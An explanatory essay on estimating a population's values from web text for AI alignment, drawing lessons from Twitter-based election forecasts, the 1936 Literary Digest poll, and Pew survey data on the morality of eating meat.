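# Inferring a population's values from web text: lessons from election forecasts based on social media

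## What it takes to read a population's values from text

Value inference from text is the practice of estimating what a group of people value, prefer or consider acceptable from what its members have written. Researchers often gather posts, comments, reviews and articles from websites into a web corpus, a large collection of text that they use to study people or to train language models. Some proposals for aligning artificial intelligence (AI), or getting AI systems to act as people would want them to, depend on this kind of inference. From 2010 on, forecasters tried a closely related method, predicting election results from posts on Twitter (now X), and their errors could be measured against the official counts.

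### One question, two answers

In May 2025, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked a random sample of 8,937 Americans whether they think eating meat is morally wrong. The respondents belong to a standing panel, which Pew recruits by writing to random household addresses from a Postal Service file and inviting the adult in each household who has the next birthday (Evans and Corichi, 2026, *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*). In the survey's tables (Evans and Corichi, 2026, *Appendix*), 4% call eating meat morally wrong, 41% call it morally acceptable, and 54% say it is not a moral issue. The share who call it wrong is 7% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over.

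Random sampling does not make the survey perfect. About 11% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey, 73% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, 35% of those who joined were still active by 2025, and 94% of the active members answered. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%. The margin of sampling error, 1.4 percentage points for the full sample and 2.0 for each half, covers only chance variation in who was selected.

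The same topic can also be studied by counting posts. For *Twitter Trends*, volunteers at Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, ran a script every day from February 2019 to March 2020 to collect the previous day's tweets containing chosen keywords. They then applied sentiment analysis, which automatically classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. Of the tweets containing the word "vegan", 53.8% were classified as positive, 21.2% as negative and 25.1% as neutral.

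Faunalytics wanted to compare keywords and never offered these figures as an estimate of moral opinion. If they were used as one, counting each positive "vegan" tweet as an objection to meat would give 54%, or 72% with neutral tweets left out, compared with 4% in the survey. The tweets and the survey are about five years apart, and the tweets may not all be American, but neither fact comes close to explaining such a large gap.

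### Sampling, reading, acting

Using web text to decide what an AI system should do involves three steps, each with its own errors. Sampling means using the people who write to represent the target population (the people whose votes, opinions or values an estimate should describe). Reading means inferring what the writers think from what they write. Acting means deciding what the system should do based on what they think.

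Sampling suffers from coverage bias when part of the target population is not on the platform or in the corpus. *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll* (Gayo-Avello, 2011) notes that 11% of American adults online used Twitter or a similar service in December 2008. There is also self-selection bias, because people on the platform choose whether to post, and those who do differ from those who do not. Faunalytics found "vegan" far more common in tweets than "vegetarian" or any word for eating less meat, although by most US estimates vegetarians somewhat outnumber vegans, and people trying to cut down outnumber both many times over. According to the Pew figures, most Americans say that eating meat is not a moral issue. People who think so have little reason to write about its morality, so the most common view in the country may be almost absent from the text.

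Counting posts instead of people also gives too much weight to the vocal minority, the small share of users who write most of the text. *Veganuary and the vegan sausage (t)rolls*, a study of tweets about a campaign to eat vegan food in January, groups users into communities by who retweets whom. The campaign's core supporters were 14% of users but produced 22% of retweets, and a community that tended to post jokes and hate aimed at vegans was 10% of users but produced 18%. Some accounts are bots, which post automatically, have no opinions and often pass for people. Murariu, Loginova and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonism versus Health*, analysed 162,000 tweets about meat, vegetarian and vegan food without removing bots, and they concede that X users do not represent the general population.

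More data does not help with any of this. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, bring the survey statistician's list of errors to AI and point out that only one of them, the chance error of random sampling, shrinks as the sample grows. (The 2008 US election, taken up later, shows how to put a number on the rest.)

Working out a person's vote, opinion or value from what they wrote is open to measurement error. The software that Faunalytics used scored many tweets about gestation crates, the narrow stalls in which farms keep pregnant pigs, as positive. Most of these tweets were petitions against the crates, but they contained the word "free" and many exclamation marks. Murariu and colleagues took "gt", which was frequent in early tweets about meat, as slang for "great" and hence as a sign of enjoyment. However, Twitter's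 data feed encoded the "greater than" sign with the same two letters, so some of the instances they read as enjoyment may be punctuation. Posts can also mention a topic without expressing a view on it. In one mixed community in the Veganuary data, 19% of posts were vegan activism, 16% were commercial promotions and 22.5% mentioned veganism only in passing.

Crude software's errors cancel over many measurements if it mistakes support for opposition about as often as the reverse. The standard defense of such software, which Gayo-Avello quotes from O'Connor and colleagues, relies on this cancellation to argue that a high error rate merely makes the detector noisy. With the gestation crates, the mistakes ran mostly one way, so a million more petitions would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

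Acting on an estimate of opinion can go wrong even if the estimate is perfect, because it doesn't settle what to do. If 4% of Americans object to meat, a designer still has to decide whether an AI system should give out a recipe for roast lamb, add a note about the objection, or ask the user. The designer can consult the wrong population, use a bad rule to combine its views, or treat what people happen to think as if it settled what is right. Rodemann and colleagues call fitting a system to observed human behaviour "empirical alignment", and for most purposes they prefer to fit it to principles that people have stated in advance.

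### Opinions, preferences, values and norms

An opinion is a view on a particular question, such as whether eating meat is wrong. A preference is a ranking of options, such as one dish or policy over another. A value is a lasting standard by which a person ranks what matters, and a norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow. These can easily differ, even on a single subject. Someone may think eating meat is wrong, prefer the taste of it, value kindness to animals, and know that her colleagues expect one another not to comment on what others eat.

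An estimate of people's preferences is a poor guide to their values, because different values can lead to the same preference. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, by Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, annotators worked through comments from a Dutch public consultation on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. One participant wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again because loneliness was "a bigger killer than Corona". The reader has to infer the value behind that preference, which the annotators' list calls mental health. Another participant could have wanted the same visits for the sake of freedom. People also rank values differently in different settings. Liscio and colleagues observe that a person who generally puts freedom above safety may put safety first in a pandemic. A ranking learned from arguments about speed limits might therefore be wrong about vaccines.

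Norms are also hard to infer from text because people seldom write down a rule that everybody follows, but write at length when somebody breaks one. A corpus therefore tends to contain much more about breaches than about how often people comply.

### Checking an estimate and correcting it

To know how wrong an estimate is, an analyst needs ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. The choice of record matters. Gayo-Avello compares two early Twitter studies that seemed to disagree about whether tweets track votes. Tumasjan and colleagues checked their estimates against the result of a German election, while O'Connor and colleagues checked theirs against American opinion polls, which have their own errors.

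The usual measure of forecast error is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference between predicted and actual vote shares, in percentage points. Suppose a forecast gives three parties 44%, 36% and 20%, and they receive 38%, 41% and 21%. The differences are 6, 5 and 1, so the MAE is 4 points. The forecast also has the wrong winner. A forecast can have a low MAE and still pick the wrong winner, or pick the right winner with a high MAE.

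Demographic weighting is the main tool for correcting an unrepresentative sample. For example, in a country where half the adults are under 40, a sample of 100 adults who post about meat might include 80 who are under 40 and 20 who are older. If 16 of the younger posters (20%) and one of the older posters (5%) say eating meat is wrong, the raw estimate is 17%. Weighting makes each age group count for half the sample, matching its share of the population. Each younger poster gets a weight of 50/80, or 0.625, and each older poster gets 50/20, or 2.5. The weighted estimate is (16 × 0.625 + 1 × 2.5) / 100 = 12.5%.

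That is right only if the people who post think like others of their age. Suppose that in both age groups people who object to meat are four times as likely to post about it as people who do not. Then the true shares are about 5.9% and 1.3%, and the national figure is about 3.6%. Weighting by age has removed only 4.5 points of an error of more than 13, because most of the error arose within the age groups, and age weights cannot correct that. The same limit applies to more refined methods such as multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), in which analysts use a statistical model to estimate opinion for each demographic type and then weight the types by their census numbers. Evans and Corichi list religion, party, voter registration and frequency of internet use among the traits on which Pew weights its panel, but a researcher working from tweets usually knows none of these.

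### The proposal, and why elections test it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sets out the idea under test in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" to mean how a person would rank whole possible futures, which includes much of what others call values. Behaviour includes the written record. Books, news reports and web pages are full of people doing things and other people approving or objecting, and Russell argues that a machine can learn what people want from these texts.

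Web text can be evidence of a population's values even if it doesn't count them as a ballot would. A historian can learn a lot about a war from one side's letters, provided she knows whose letters they are. But it is risky to assume that views appear in the text in the same proportions as in the population, and election forecasters who counted tweets assumed almost exactly that.

Voters in an election answer one question on a fixed day, and officials publish the result. Values have no comparable record, and the nearest thing to ground truth is a survey like Pew's. Elections also isolate the problems of sampling and reading, because the law already determines what follows from a count of votes. Votes are far simpler to infer than values, so if a method gets votes badly wrong, that failure needs explaining before anyone trusts the method with values. Success with votes would be weaker evidence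 that a method works for values than failure would be that it doesn't.

Published results are subject to publication bias, because positive findings tend to be published and negative ones tend not to be. Gayo-Avello warned in 2011 that this "file drawer effect" was already making Twitter forecasts look better than they were, and he cited an older example of how confidence in a huge sample can mislead.

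### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest* was an American weekly that ran postal polls before presidential elections. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million cards, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers, and nearly 2.4 million came back. The magazine printed the figures "exactly as received" in its final report, *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936). The Republican, Alf Landon, had 54% of the vote in the poll and President Franklin Roosevelt had 41%, but Roosevelt won the election with 61%.

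Most textbooks blame the Digest's wrong forecast on coverage bias, because its mailing list favoured people with cars and telephones, who in the Depression were well off and voted Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, traces this explanation to George Gallup and the other new pollsters, who were selling a rival product. The political scientist Peverill Squire tested it in 1988 using a May 1937 survey by Gallup's own organisation. The survey asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a Digest card and whether they had sent it back. Car and telephone owners, taken together, had backed Roosevelt. Squire concluded that the magazine would at least have named the right winner if everyone who received a card had returned it. Non-response, a form of self-selection, had turned a Roosevelt majority on the mailing list into a Landon majority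 among the replies.

It is less certain how much of the error came from each cause. Squire's rough calculation attributed 11 points to the mailing list and 7 to non-response. Lusinchi reweighted the same survey to match known totals and got nearly the reverse. Of the votes for the two main candidates, Roosevelt had 62.5% in the electorate, 56.6% on the mailing list and 42.9% among the replies, which attributes 5.9 points to the list and 13.7 to non-response. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on 764 people who remembered receiving a card, 64% of whom said they had returned it when the true rate was 24%, and because Lusinchi had to use a correction derived from respondents to adjust the figures for non-respondents. Squire and Lusinchi agree that non-response contributed greatly to the error. It is harder to detect on the web, where an analyst has no mailing list from which to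 work out who didn't respond.

The Digest could have made a better forecast with the data it had, because its cards also asked how people had voted in 1932. Chance, Kerr and Palmer use those answers to reweight the poll in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*. Of those who reported a 1932 vote, 50.7% said Republican, against a true share of 39.65%, so each past Republican's card should count for 0.3965/0.507, or 0.782, and each past Democrat's for 1.197. Applying such ratios state by state gives Roosevelt 276 of the 531 electoral votes, enough to win, but he actually won 523. The correction missed most of the landslide even though past vote is about as good a weighting variable as a pollster could have.

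The Digest had named the right president every time before 1936, but it did have a warning. Its 1928 poll overstated the Republican share in every state, and by 5.1 points nationally. Because the bias favored Herbert Hoover, the Republican who won, the Digest still named the winner and pronounced its poll 95% accurate. In 1932 the average error across the states almost vanished, for reasons that had little to do with the method, which had not changed. Chance and colleagues show that subtracting the 1932 errors from the 1936 figures would have moved only a net 35 electoral votes, leaving Landon as the predicted winner.

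## Germany 2009: a reported success and the published record that followed

The *Literary Digest* made a run of correct forecasts before it failed, and forecasting from Twitter also began with a success. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) reported in *Predicting Elections with Twitter* that the number of tweets naming each party had closely matched the result of Germany's federal election on 27 September 2009.

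### Counting mentions as votes

The four researchers, from the Technical University of Munich, collected 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September. Each tweet named one of the six parties with seats in the national parliament or one of their better-known politicians. The parties were Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), the Left and the Greens.

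The forecast for each party's vote share was its share of all mentions of the six parties. The CDU had 30,886 of the 102,666 mentions, or 30.1%, and won 29.0% of the votes cast for the six parties. The largest error was for the Greens, who had 8.0% of mentions and 11.3% of votes. The mean absolute error over the six parties was 1.65 points, and the forecast ranked them in the correct order.

The paper also includes a good deal of language analysis. The researchers machine-translated the tweets into English and profiled each politician with a program that counts words associated with anger, certainty, money and other themes. The forecast uses none of this analysis, so a tweet calling the SPD hopeless counts for the party as much as a tweet from one of its canvassers.

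Tumasjan and colleagues wrote that the number of tweets mentioning a party "can be considered a plausible reflection of the vote share". They reported an accuracy close to that of polls, although the polls were somewhat more accurate. They called Twitter a valid real-time indicator of political sentiment and suggested that it could complement surveys.

The researchers knew their sample was unusual. Only 4% of the users had written more than 40% of the messages, and the researchers accepted that Twitter users might not represent the electorate. They also cited earlier work that should have made them cautious. In German blogs before the 2005 election, small parties were far too prominent, and on a Canadian message board the party that went on to win an absolute majority drew only 27.2% of party mentions. The researchers were surprised that heavy users had not distorted the Twitter figures in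 the same way. Like the *Digest*, they trusted in size, suggesting that the large number of people on Twitter might make the whole stream more representative.

### Which tweets, which parties, which days

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen, researchers at the universities of Bamberg and Mainz, had collected their own tweets during the campaign. In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009* (2011), they repeated the count for the same six parties and dates and got an MAE of 1.51 points, slightly lower than the original. Their result confirmed the reported match.

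However, the second collection contained 178,825 party mentions, over 70% more than the first. The reason can't be determined, because Tumasjan and colleagues did not describe how they obtained their tweets. The Greens had 8.0% of mentions in one collection and 14.2% in the other, compared with the 11.3% they won in the election. A party's forecast could evidently change by several points depending on how a team collected its tweets.

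The choice of parties made a much bigger difference. The Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet policy, also stood in 2009 and had many supporters online. When Jungherr and colleagues added it to the count, it received more mentions than any other party.

| Party | Mentions, six parties (Tumasjan and colleagues) | Votes, six parties | Mentions, seven parties (Jungherr and colleagues) | Votes, seven parties |
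|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 30.1% | 29.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| CSU | 5.6% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| SPD | 26.6% | 24.5% | 14.7% | 24.0% |
| FDP | 17.3% | 15.5% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Left | 12.4% | 12.7% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Greens | 8.0% | 11.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Pirates | not counted | not counted | 34.8% | 2.1% |
| MAE | 1.65 points | | over 9 points | |

Half of the new error comes from the Pirates' own forecast, which is nearly 33 points too high. The other half arises because the shares must add up to 100%, so every mention of the Pirates lowers the other parties' forecasts.

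Tumasjan's team gave no reason for counting only the parties in parliament. An obvious one is that nobody expected the Pirates to win seats, but that expectation came largely from opinion polls. A forecaster who needs polls to decide which parties to count does not have an independent alternative to polling.

The choice of dates was also unexplained. The period ran from 13 August, an ordinary Thursday, to 19 September, a Saturday eight days before the vote. Jungherr and colleagues tested seven periods, excluding the Pirates, and the original one gave the smallest error. Including tweets up to election day raised the MAE from 1.51 to 2.13 points. With the end date fixed, each later start raised it further, to 3.34 for the last three days. Polls, by contrast, normally become more accurate as an election approaches.

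The choice of dates alone would not have ruined the forecast. *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data* (Gayo-Avello, 2013) reports that predicting a repeat of the previous German result would have given an MAE of 3.75 points, higher than the forecast's MAE in the worst of the seven periods. The forecast's main weakness is that it works only for parties that someone has already judged to be serious.

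### The original authors' defence

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates*. According to Gayo-Avello's *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), they said that tweets should complement polls, not replace them, and that the forecast had not been the main finding of their 2010 paper. Gayo-Avello thought this was a retreat and pointed out that the paper's title included "predicting elections with Twitter". However, they had already written about complementing polls in the 2010 paper.

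In *Election Forecasts With Twitter* (2011), the longer journal version of their study, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues concede that their sample is unrepresentative but argue that it can still be accurate. They compare Twitter to a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out according to an election result. Traders are not typical voters and tend to favour their own party, yet prices on the best-known American market were more accurate than the corresponding large polls 76% of the time. On this view, a crowd can judge well if its members are diverse, independent and decentralised, and if something aggregates what they know. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues suggest that follower numbers and retweets do this on Twitter, as prices do in a market.

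The comparison with markets is weak mainly because a Pirate supporter can post fifty tweets without losing anything. Traders lose money if they buy contracts on a party that does badly, so even enthusiasts have a reason to ask how the party will actually do. The forecast also counts mentions without using follower numbers, and it is doubtful that the messages were independent, since 19.1% of those in the 2010 paper were retweets. Very few of the people tweeting about the Pirates can have expected them to win a third of the vote, so even if Twitter was aggregating expectations, counting mentions was not a way to extract them.

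### Attention and support

In *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2016) ran a fuller test using the next federal election, held in September 2013. They bought access to Twitter's archive and kept the 1.39 million politically relevant messages from users who had set their interface to German. They included eight parties, among them the Pirates and Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a new party opposed to the euro, and compared several ways of estimating votes from tweets.

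For Germany's 2013 federal election, published polls had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.07 percentage points. Using the 2009 result as the forecast, with the new AfD left out, gave an MAE of 3.58 points. Forecasts based on shares of tweets naming a party had an MAE of 7.36 points, and those based on shares of hashtags, the labels that users attach to tweets, had an MAE of 9.68 points. The hashtag count put the Pirates at 29%, but they won 2.2% of the vote.

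Jungherr and colleagues tried three ways of replacing the crude count with a count of only the tweets that praise a party, and each made the forecast worse. Classifying a sample of 6,479 tweets by hand gave an MAE of 13.08 points, and using a statistical classifier gave 14.79. Counting hashtags that users had marked with a plus sign to show approval, such as "#cdu+", gave 16.77.

Human readers make far fewer mistakes about tone than software does, so hand-coding should have brought the forecast closer to the result if misreading had been the main problem. Instead, it left mainly the tweets of committed supporters, who were concentrated in two small parties, and more accurate reading cannot correct for who chose to write. Some 1,010 users posted 24,845 approving hashtag messages about the AfD, about 25 each. The CDU, which won seven times as many votes, got 3,133 such messages from 714 users.

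Party mentions on Twitter followed the news. Mentions of the CDU and SPD jumped on the day of the televised debate between their leaders. FDP mentions jumped on 15 September, when the party unexpectedly failed to get into the Bavarian state parliament, and stayed high for the last week as people speculated that it would fail nationally too. Over the whole campaign, the FDP had nearly 17% of party mentions, but it won 4.8% of the vote and lost its seats in the national parliament. Polls barely moved, and the daily Twitter shares showed no systematic relationship with them, either on the same day or when one series was shifted by a day or more.

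Jungherr and colleagues conclude that mentions measure attention to a party rather than support for it. They criticise earlier studies for testing only convergent validity, which is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. A measure also needs discriminant validity, which means that it doesn't simply track something else that often accompanies its target. Attention and support often go together because large parties get more news coverage and more conversation, which probably explains the 2009 match. Among six established parties, size drove both mentions and votes, and the Pirates broke the pattern because they were small but much discussed.

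The paper adds that one dull campaign in a country where few people used Twitter cannot settle whether tweet counts can predict elections elsewhere. Counts may do better where the same parties dominate online and at the polls, but an analyst would need to know that beforehand from another source. The same difficulty applies to counting references to a value in a web corpus, because people may write a lot about honesty when they prize it or when a scandal has just exposed a liar.

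### Forecasts made after the event

The German paper started a line of research, and other successes soon followed. Tumasjan and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which the most-mentioned candidate won in more than 80% of constituencies, and a British website's count that came within 1.75 points of the parties' national shares in 2010. In May 2012 Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, reviewed the literature and objected to the word "prediction" because he had "not found a single paper predicting a future result". Every team had analysed its tweets after the election and then reported that it could have forecast the result.

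Gayo-Avello also found no agreement on what counts as a vote on Twitter. Some researchers counted tweets, others counted users, and others scored sentiment in different ways. They also checked their estimates against different benchmarks, including polls, the popular vote and seats won. The choice of benchmark can change the verdict on a study. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos, who studied the Dutch Senate election of 2011, measured their errors in seats and concluded that counting tweets was a poor method. When Gayo-Avello converted their seats into percentages, he got a mean absolute error of 1.33 points or less, which is competitive with polls.

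The meta-analysis compares each method with a forecast that the previous election's result will repeat. The table gives its MAE figures, in percentage points, for the elections outside the United States.

| Election | Previous result repeated | Tweet counts | Sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | none |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | none |
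| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 or 1.33 | 2.00 |
| French presidency, 2012 | 4.70 | none | 3.26 |
| French parliament, 2012 | 4.68 | none | 2.38 |

These figures look rather good for Twitter, though several of the wins are weaker than they appear. Tweet counts beat the previous result in three of the four elections where researchers tried them, but lost to it in both of the American studies that Gayo-Avello included. The German figure leaves out the Pirates, and the other tweet counts also covered only major parties. The Irish sentiment method was trained on polls about the same election and was still less accurate than those polls. The French parliamentary study overstated the far left and understated the far right, which suggests a biased sample whose errors happened to stay small on average.

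He counted 16 attempts, of which about half had succeeded. Most of the contests had only two parties or candidates with a real chance, so guessing would have done about as well. In the 2012 preprint of the meta-analysis, he advised researchers to give up counting tweets altogether. In the published version, he instead recommended trying the method on as many elections as possible to find out whether it can consistently beat a simple baseline.

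### How a method that does not work can succeed in print

Publication bias and flexible analysis can together produce a run of successes from a method that has no predictive value. Suppose such a method comes close to the election result by luck one time in five, and 100 teams each try it once, so that 20 succeed. If all 20 publish but only one in ten of the other teams does, readers see 20 successes and 8 failures, and the method appears to work 71% of the time.

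Suppose each team instead tries three versions of the analysis, for example with different dates, and reports the best. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one comes close is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Forty-nine teams then have a success to publish, and about five of the other 51 publish a failure, so the method appears to work in 91% of papers. In practice, the versions share many of the same tweets, so they aren't independent and the effect is smaller. But researchers can choose from more than three versions. For the German forecast, seven sets of dates, each with and without the Pirates, give 14.

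When researchers already know who won, sensible-looking decisions tend to move the estimate towards the actual result, even if nobody cheats. A team whose figures show the Pirate Party winning a German election will reasonably suspect its list of parties and drop the Pirates, but it would have no such reason to recheck figures that matched the result. Gayo-Avello calls this unintentional data dredging and thinks that it, or luck, may account for some of the positive results. He also notes that publication bias reinforces itself, because once positive findings are the norm, editors and reviewers expect more proof from anyone who contradicts them.

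The remedy is to publish the forecast before the election. Researchers then have to choose the parties, dates and counting rule before anyone knows which choices will turn out well, and there is a public record if the forecast fails. Elections happen all the time, as Gayo-Avello remarked, so a team with a working method has many chances to show that it works.

### More Tweets, More Votes

The most careful of the positive studies was *More Tweets, More Votes* (DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues, 2013), from Indiana University. It used a random sample of about 10% of all tweets from the three months before the 2010 and 2012 US elections, of which 542,969 named a candidate for the House of Representatives. For each of 795 contested races, it compared the Republican's share of the two candidates' mentions with the Republican's share of the vote.

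In 2010, each extra percentage point in a Republican candidate's share of mentions was associated with an extra 0.268 points of the vote. The fitted line predicts 37% of the vote for a Republican with no mentions and about 64% for one with every mention. This is a much weaker result than the German claim, because the share of mentions does not match the share of votes. The share of mentions alone accounts for 26% of the variation in the vote between districts.

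A fuller model added variables that political scientists already use, including whether the Republican already held the seat, how the district had voted for president in 2008, and its racial make-up. The tweet coefficient fell from 0.268 to 0.022, so more than nine-tenths of the apparent effect of tweets disappeared once the model included facts that anyone could have looked up before the campaign. Ten extra points of mentions now went with about a fifth of a point of the vote, while already holding the seat went with 11 points. The remaining tweet coefficient is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not zero.

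DiGrazia and colleagues stress that the association survives these controls and suggest that social media could be developed into an alternative to polls, especially in House races, which pollsters often ignore. Their study avoids several of the German paper's faults. Counting each user once gave almost the same result as counting every tweet, so the association did not come from a few fanatical posters. August, September and October each gave similar results, so the choice of dates mattered little. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) quoted the working paper's abstract that April in *The Tweets-Votes Curve*. The working paper covered only 2010, and the published version found nearly the same slope, 0.288, in 2012.

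Yet the study is not a forecast. It fitted a new line to the 2012 results instead of applying the 2010 line to them and measuring the error. It also had no controls for 2012, because the district boundaries had changed, so it repeated only the simple association. Nor does it report how well the 2010 controls would have done without tweets, the comparison a forecaster most needs.

Their explanation of why tweets track votes also involves attention. People may talk more about strong candidates, whether they like them or not. The districts where the model did worst tended to be safe seats, where there was little to discuss.

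According to *Trouble convincing reviewers social media is legitimate?*, a notice about the working paper posted to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), the researchers counted candidates' full names because Twitter handles and hashtags "don't work as well". That choice may be sound, but they made it after comparing alternatives with known results. The notice expressed the hope that the paper would win over sceptical reviewers. The press was already interested. In *National Coverage for "More Tweets, More Votes"*, the Indiana research centre CNetS lists NPR, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and the *Atlantic* among the outlets that covered the paper.

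### Testing on the next election

Researchers can guard against a model that merely memorises its examples by testing it on data they held back. Gayo-Avello describes such a test by Shi and colleagues, who modelled candidates' poll standings in the 2011 Republican primary campaign from Twitter measures such as the number of tweets and followers. They fitted the model to the first 90% of the polls and tested it on the last 10%. It did reasonably well, and much better than tweet counts or sentiment scores from the same data. But the last weeks of a campaign have much the same candidates and issues as the weeks before, so a model can pass this test and still fail at the next election. Gayo-Avello recommends building models on a series of elections, as traditional forecasters do.

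Livne and colleagues compared predictions made with and without Twitter data, a comparison missing from *More Tweets, More Votes*. They used data on 700 candidates in the 2010 US races. A model based on facts such as party and incumbency predicted 81.5% of results correctly. Adding tweets written by the candidates, rather than by the public, raised this to 83.8%, and also adding the candidates' Twitter connections raised it to about 88%.

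When Jungherr and colleagues surveyed the field in 2016, researchers still usually did their analysis after the election. The survey cites Huberty's 2015 paper, *Can We Vote with Our Tweet?*, on this point and lists it among the studies that contradict the positive findings. Three years earlier, Gayo-Avello had concluded that social media may offer a glimpse of an election result, but that nobody had strong evidence that it could replace polls. He advised researchers to replace fixed lists of positive and negative words with better sentiment analysis, and to report every MAE beside that of a simple baseline. His count of successes omits any failures that researchers didn't write up, so the true success rate is probably below one in two.

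## The United States 2008: self-selected users and the limits of a large sample

Gayo-Avello had tried and failed to forecast an election from Twitter before he reviewed other people's attempts. Soon after the US presidential election of 4 November 2008, in which the Democrat Barack Obama beat the Republican John McCain, he collected tweets from the campaign to see whether they could have predicted the result. They indicated that Obama would win Texas, which McCain won by nearly 12 points. He published the failure in his 2011 paper on the *Literary Digest* comparison, in enough detail to show where much of the error came from.

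### A sample that looked sound

He asked Twitter's search service for up to 100 tweets per candidate, per county, per day, searching for "Obama" or "Biden" for the Democrats and "McCain" or "Palin" for the Republicans. The service held only recent tweets, so he had to work fast and could not cover the whole country. He chose California (a Democratic stronghold), Texas (a Republican one) and six swing states. He then searched the feeds of the users he had found for earlier tweets, back to 1 June. In total he collected about 250,000 tweets from 20,000 users. Only 105 of these users were in Montana, so he dropped it, leaving seven states.

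The data passed every check he could make without knowing how people had voted. The correlation between a state's population and its number of users was 0.99. Tweets peaked around the conventions, the debates and election day, then fell away. Mentions of the Republican ticket overtook mentions of the Democratic one when McCain chose Sarah Palin as his running mate, which was also when he first led the national polls. The collection included far more people than a national poll. If the 4,358 Texan users had been a random sample, the margin of error for Texas would have been under 2 points.

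None of this shows whether the users voted like their neighbours. Even if only Democrats had tweeted, California would have had more users than Indiana, and the debates would have set off bursts of tweets.

### Four ways to guess a vote

The German forecast counted tweets, but Gayo-Avello inferred a vote for each user and then counted users. He tried four methods. The simplest gave each user's vote to the candidate they mentioned most. The next scored each tweet using a list of positive and negative words, and gave the user's vote to the candidate with the better score. The third, Vote & Flip, added rules for negations such as "not". The last, semantic orientation, scored phrases by how they were distributed among tweets from users who had openly said how they would vote. It identified "far left" as a sign of opposition to Obama, and "Paris Hilton" as a sign of opposition to McCain.

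Gayo-Avello could test these methods because a website called TwitVote had asked people to tweet their vote on election day. About 2,000 of his users had done so, and 86.6% of them had voted for Obama. His baseline was a random guess informed only by that figure. Labeling 86.6% of the users as Obama voters at random would be right 76.8% of the time (0.866² + 0.134²).

| Method | Right overall | Right when it chose Obama | Right when it chose McCain |
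|---|---|---|---|
| Informed random guess | 76.8% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Word list | 61.9% | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| Most-mentioned candidate | 50.7% | 82.4% | 7.8% |
| Vote & Flip | 50.6% | 92.7% | 10.7% |
| Semantic orientation | 36.7% | 92.3% | 15.6% |

All four methods were right less often than the random guess. Gayo-Avello used the word list for his forecast because it had the best overall accuracy of the four and was best at finding McCain voters. He said, however, that no real application could rely on it.

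The scores in the table imply that the word list assigned about 64% of the declared Obama voters and about 51% of the declared McCain voters to Obama. At those rates, the estimate of Obama's support could only range from about 51%, for a sample made up entirely of McCain voters, to about 64%, for a sample made up entirely of Obama voters, because errors this lopsided do not cancel out.

### Seven states

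The table gives Obama's share of the vote for the two main candidates. Two of the columns show the estimates after Gayo-Avello weighted users by age and the estimates that the TwitVote declarations alone would have given.

| State | Actual result | Word-list forecast | Weighted by age | Declared votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 62.3% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 91.9% |
| Florida | 51.4% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 81.3% |
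| Indiana | 50.5% | 64.7% | 59.3% | 87.9% |
| Missouri | 50.1% | 68.1% | 67.1% | 83.6% |
| North Carolina | 50.2% | 66.6% | 68.4% | 98.4% |
| Ohio | 52.3% | 59.8% | 58.1% | 86.6% |
| Texas | 44.1% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| MAE | | 13.1 points | 11.6 points | 35.1 points |

(The Missouri result in the paper seems to be McCain's share, since he narrowly won the state. Obama's was 49.9%, which makes no real difference to the MAE.)

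The forecast has Obama winning all seven states by similar margins. It is almost perfect for California, but only because California's actual vote was close to what the method predicted for every state. Guessing 50% for each state would have given an MAE of 3.2 points. Among 17 national telephone polls that year, eight came within one point of the final margin and most of the others within three.

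The declared votes are the most reliable evidence of what these users thought, but they give by far the worst forecast. The word list had greatly overestimated McCain's support among the users, which hid part of the sample's bias. Jungherr and colleagues had the same problem in Germany in 2013, when reading tweets by hand made their forecast worse. However, TwitVote users chose to announce their votes, so they may have favored Obama even more than the other 18,000 did.

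### Who was missing

To be included in the data, a Texan voter had to use Twitter, post publicly, give a recognisable location, name a candidate and appear in the search results. The first requirement introduces coverage bias, and the next three introduce self-selection bias because users decide what to post and what to put on their profiles. Only about half of the profiles had a usable location. The search service then returned only a fraction of the tweets, and outsiders could not inspect the rules it used to select them.

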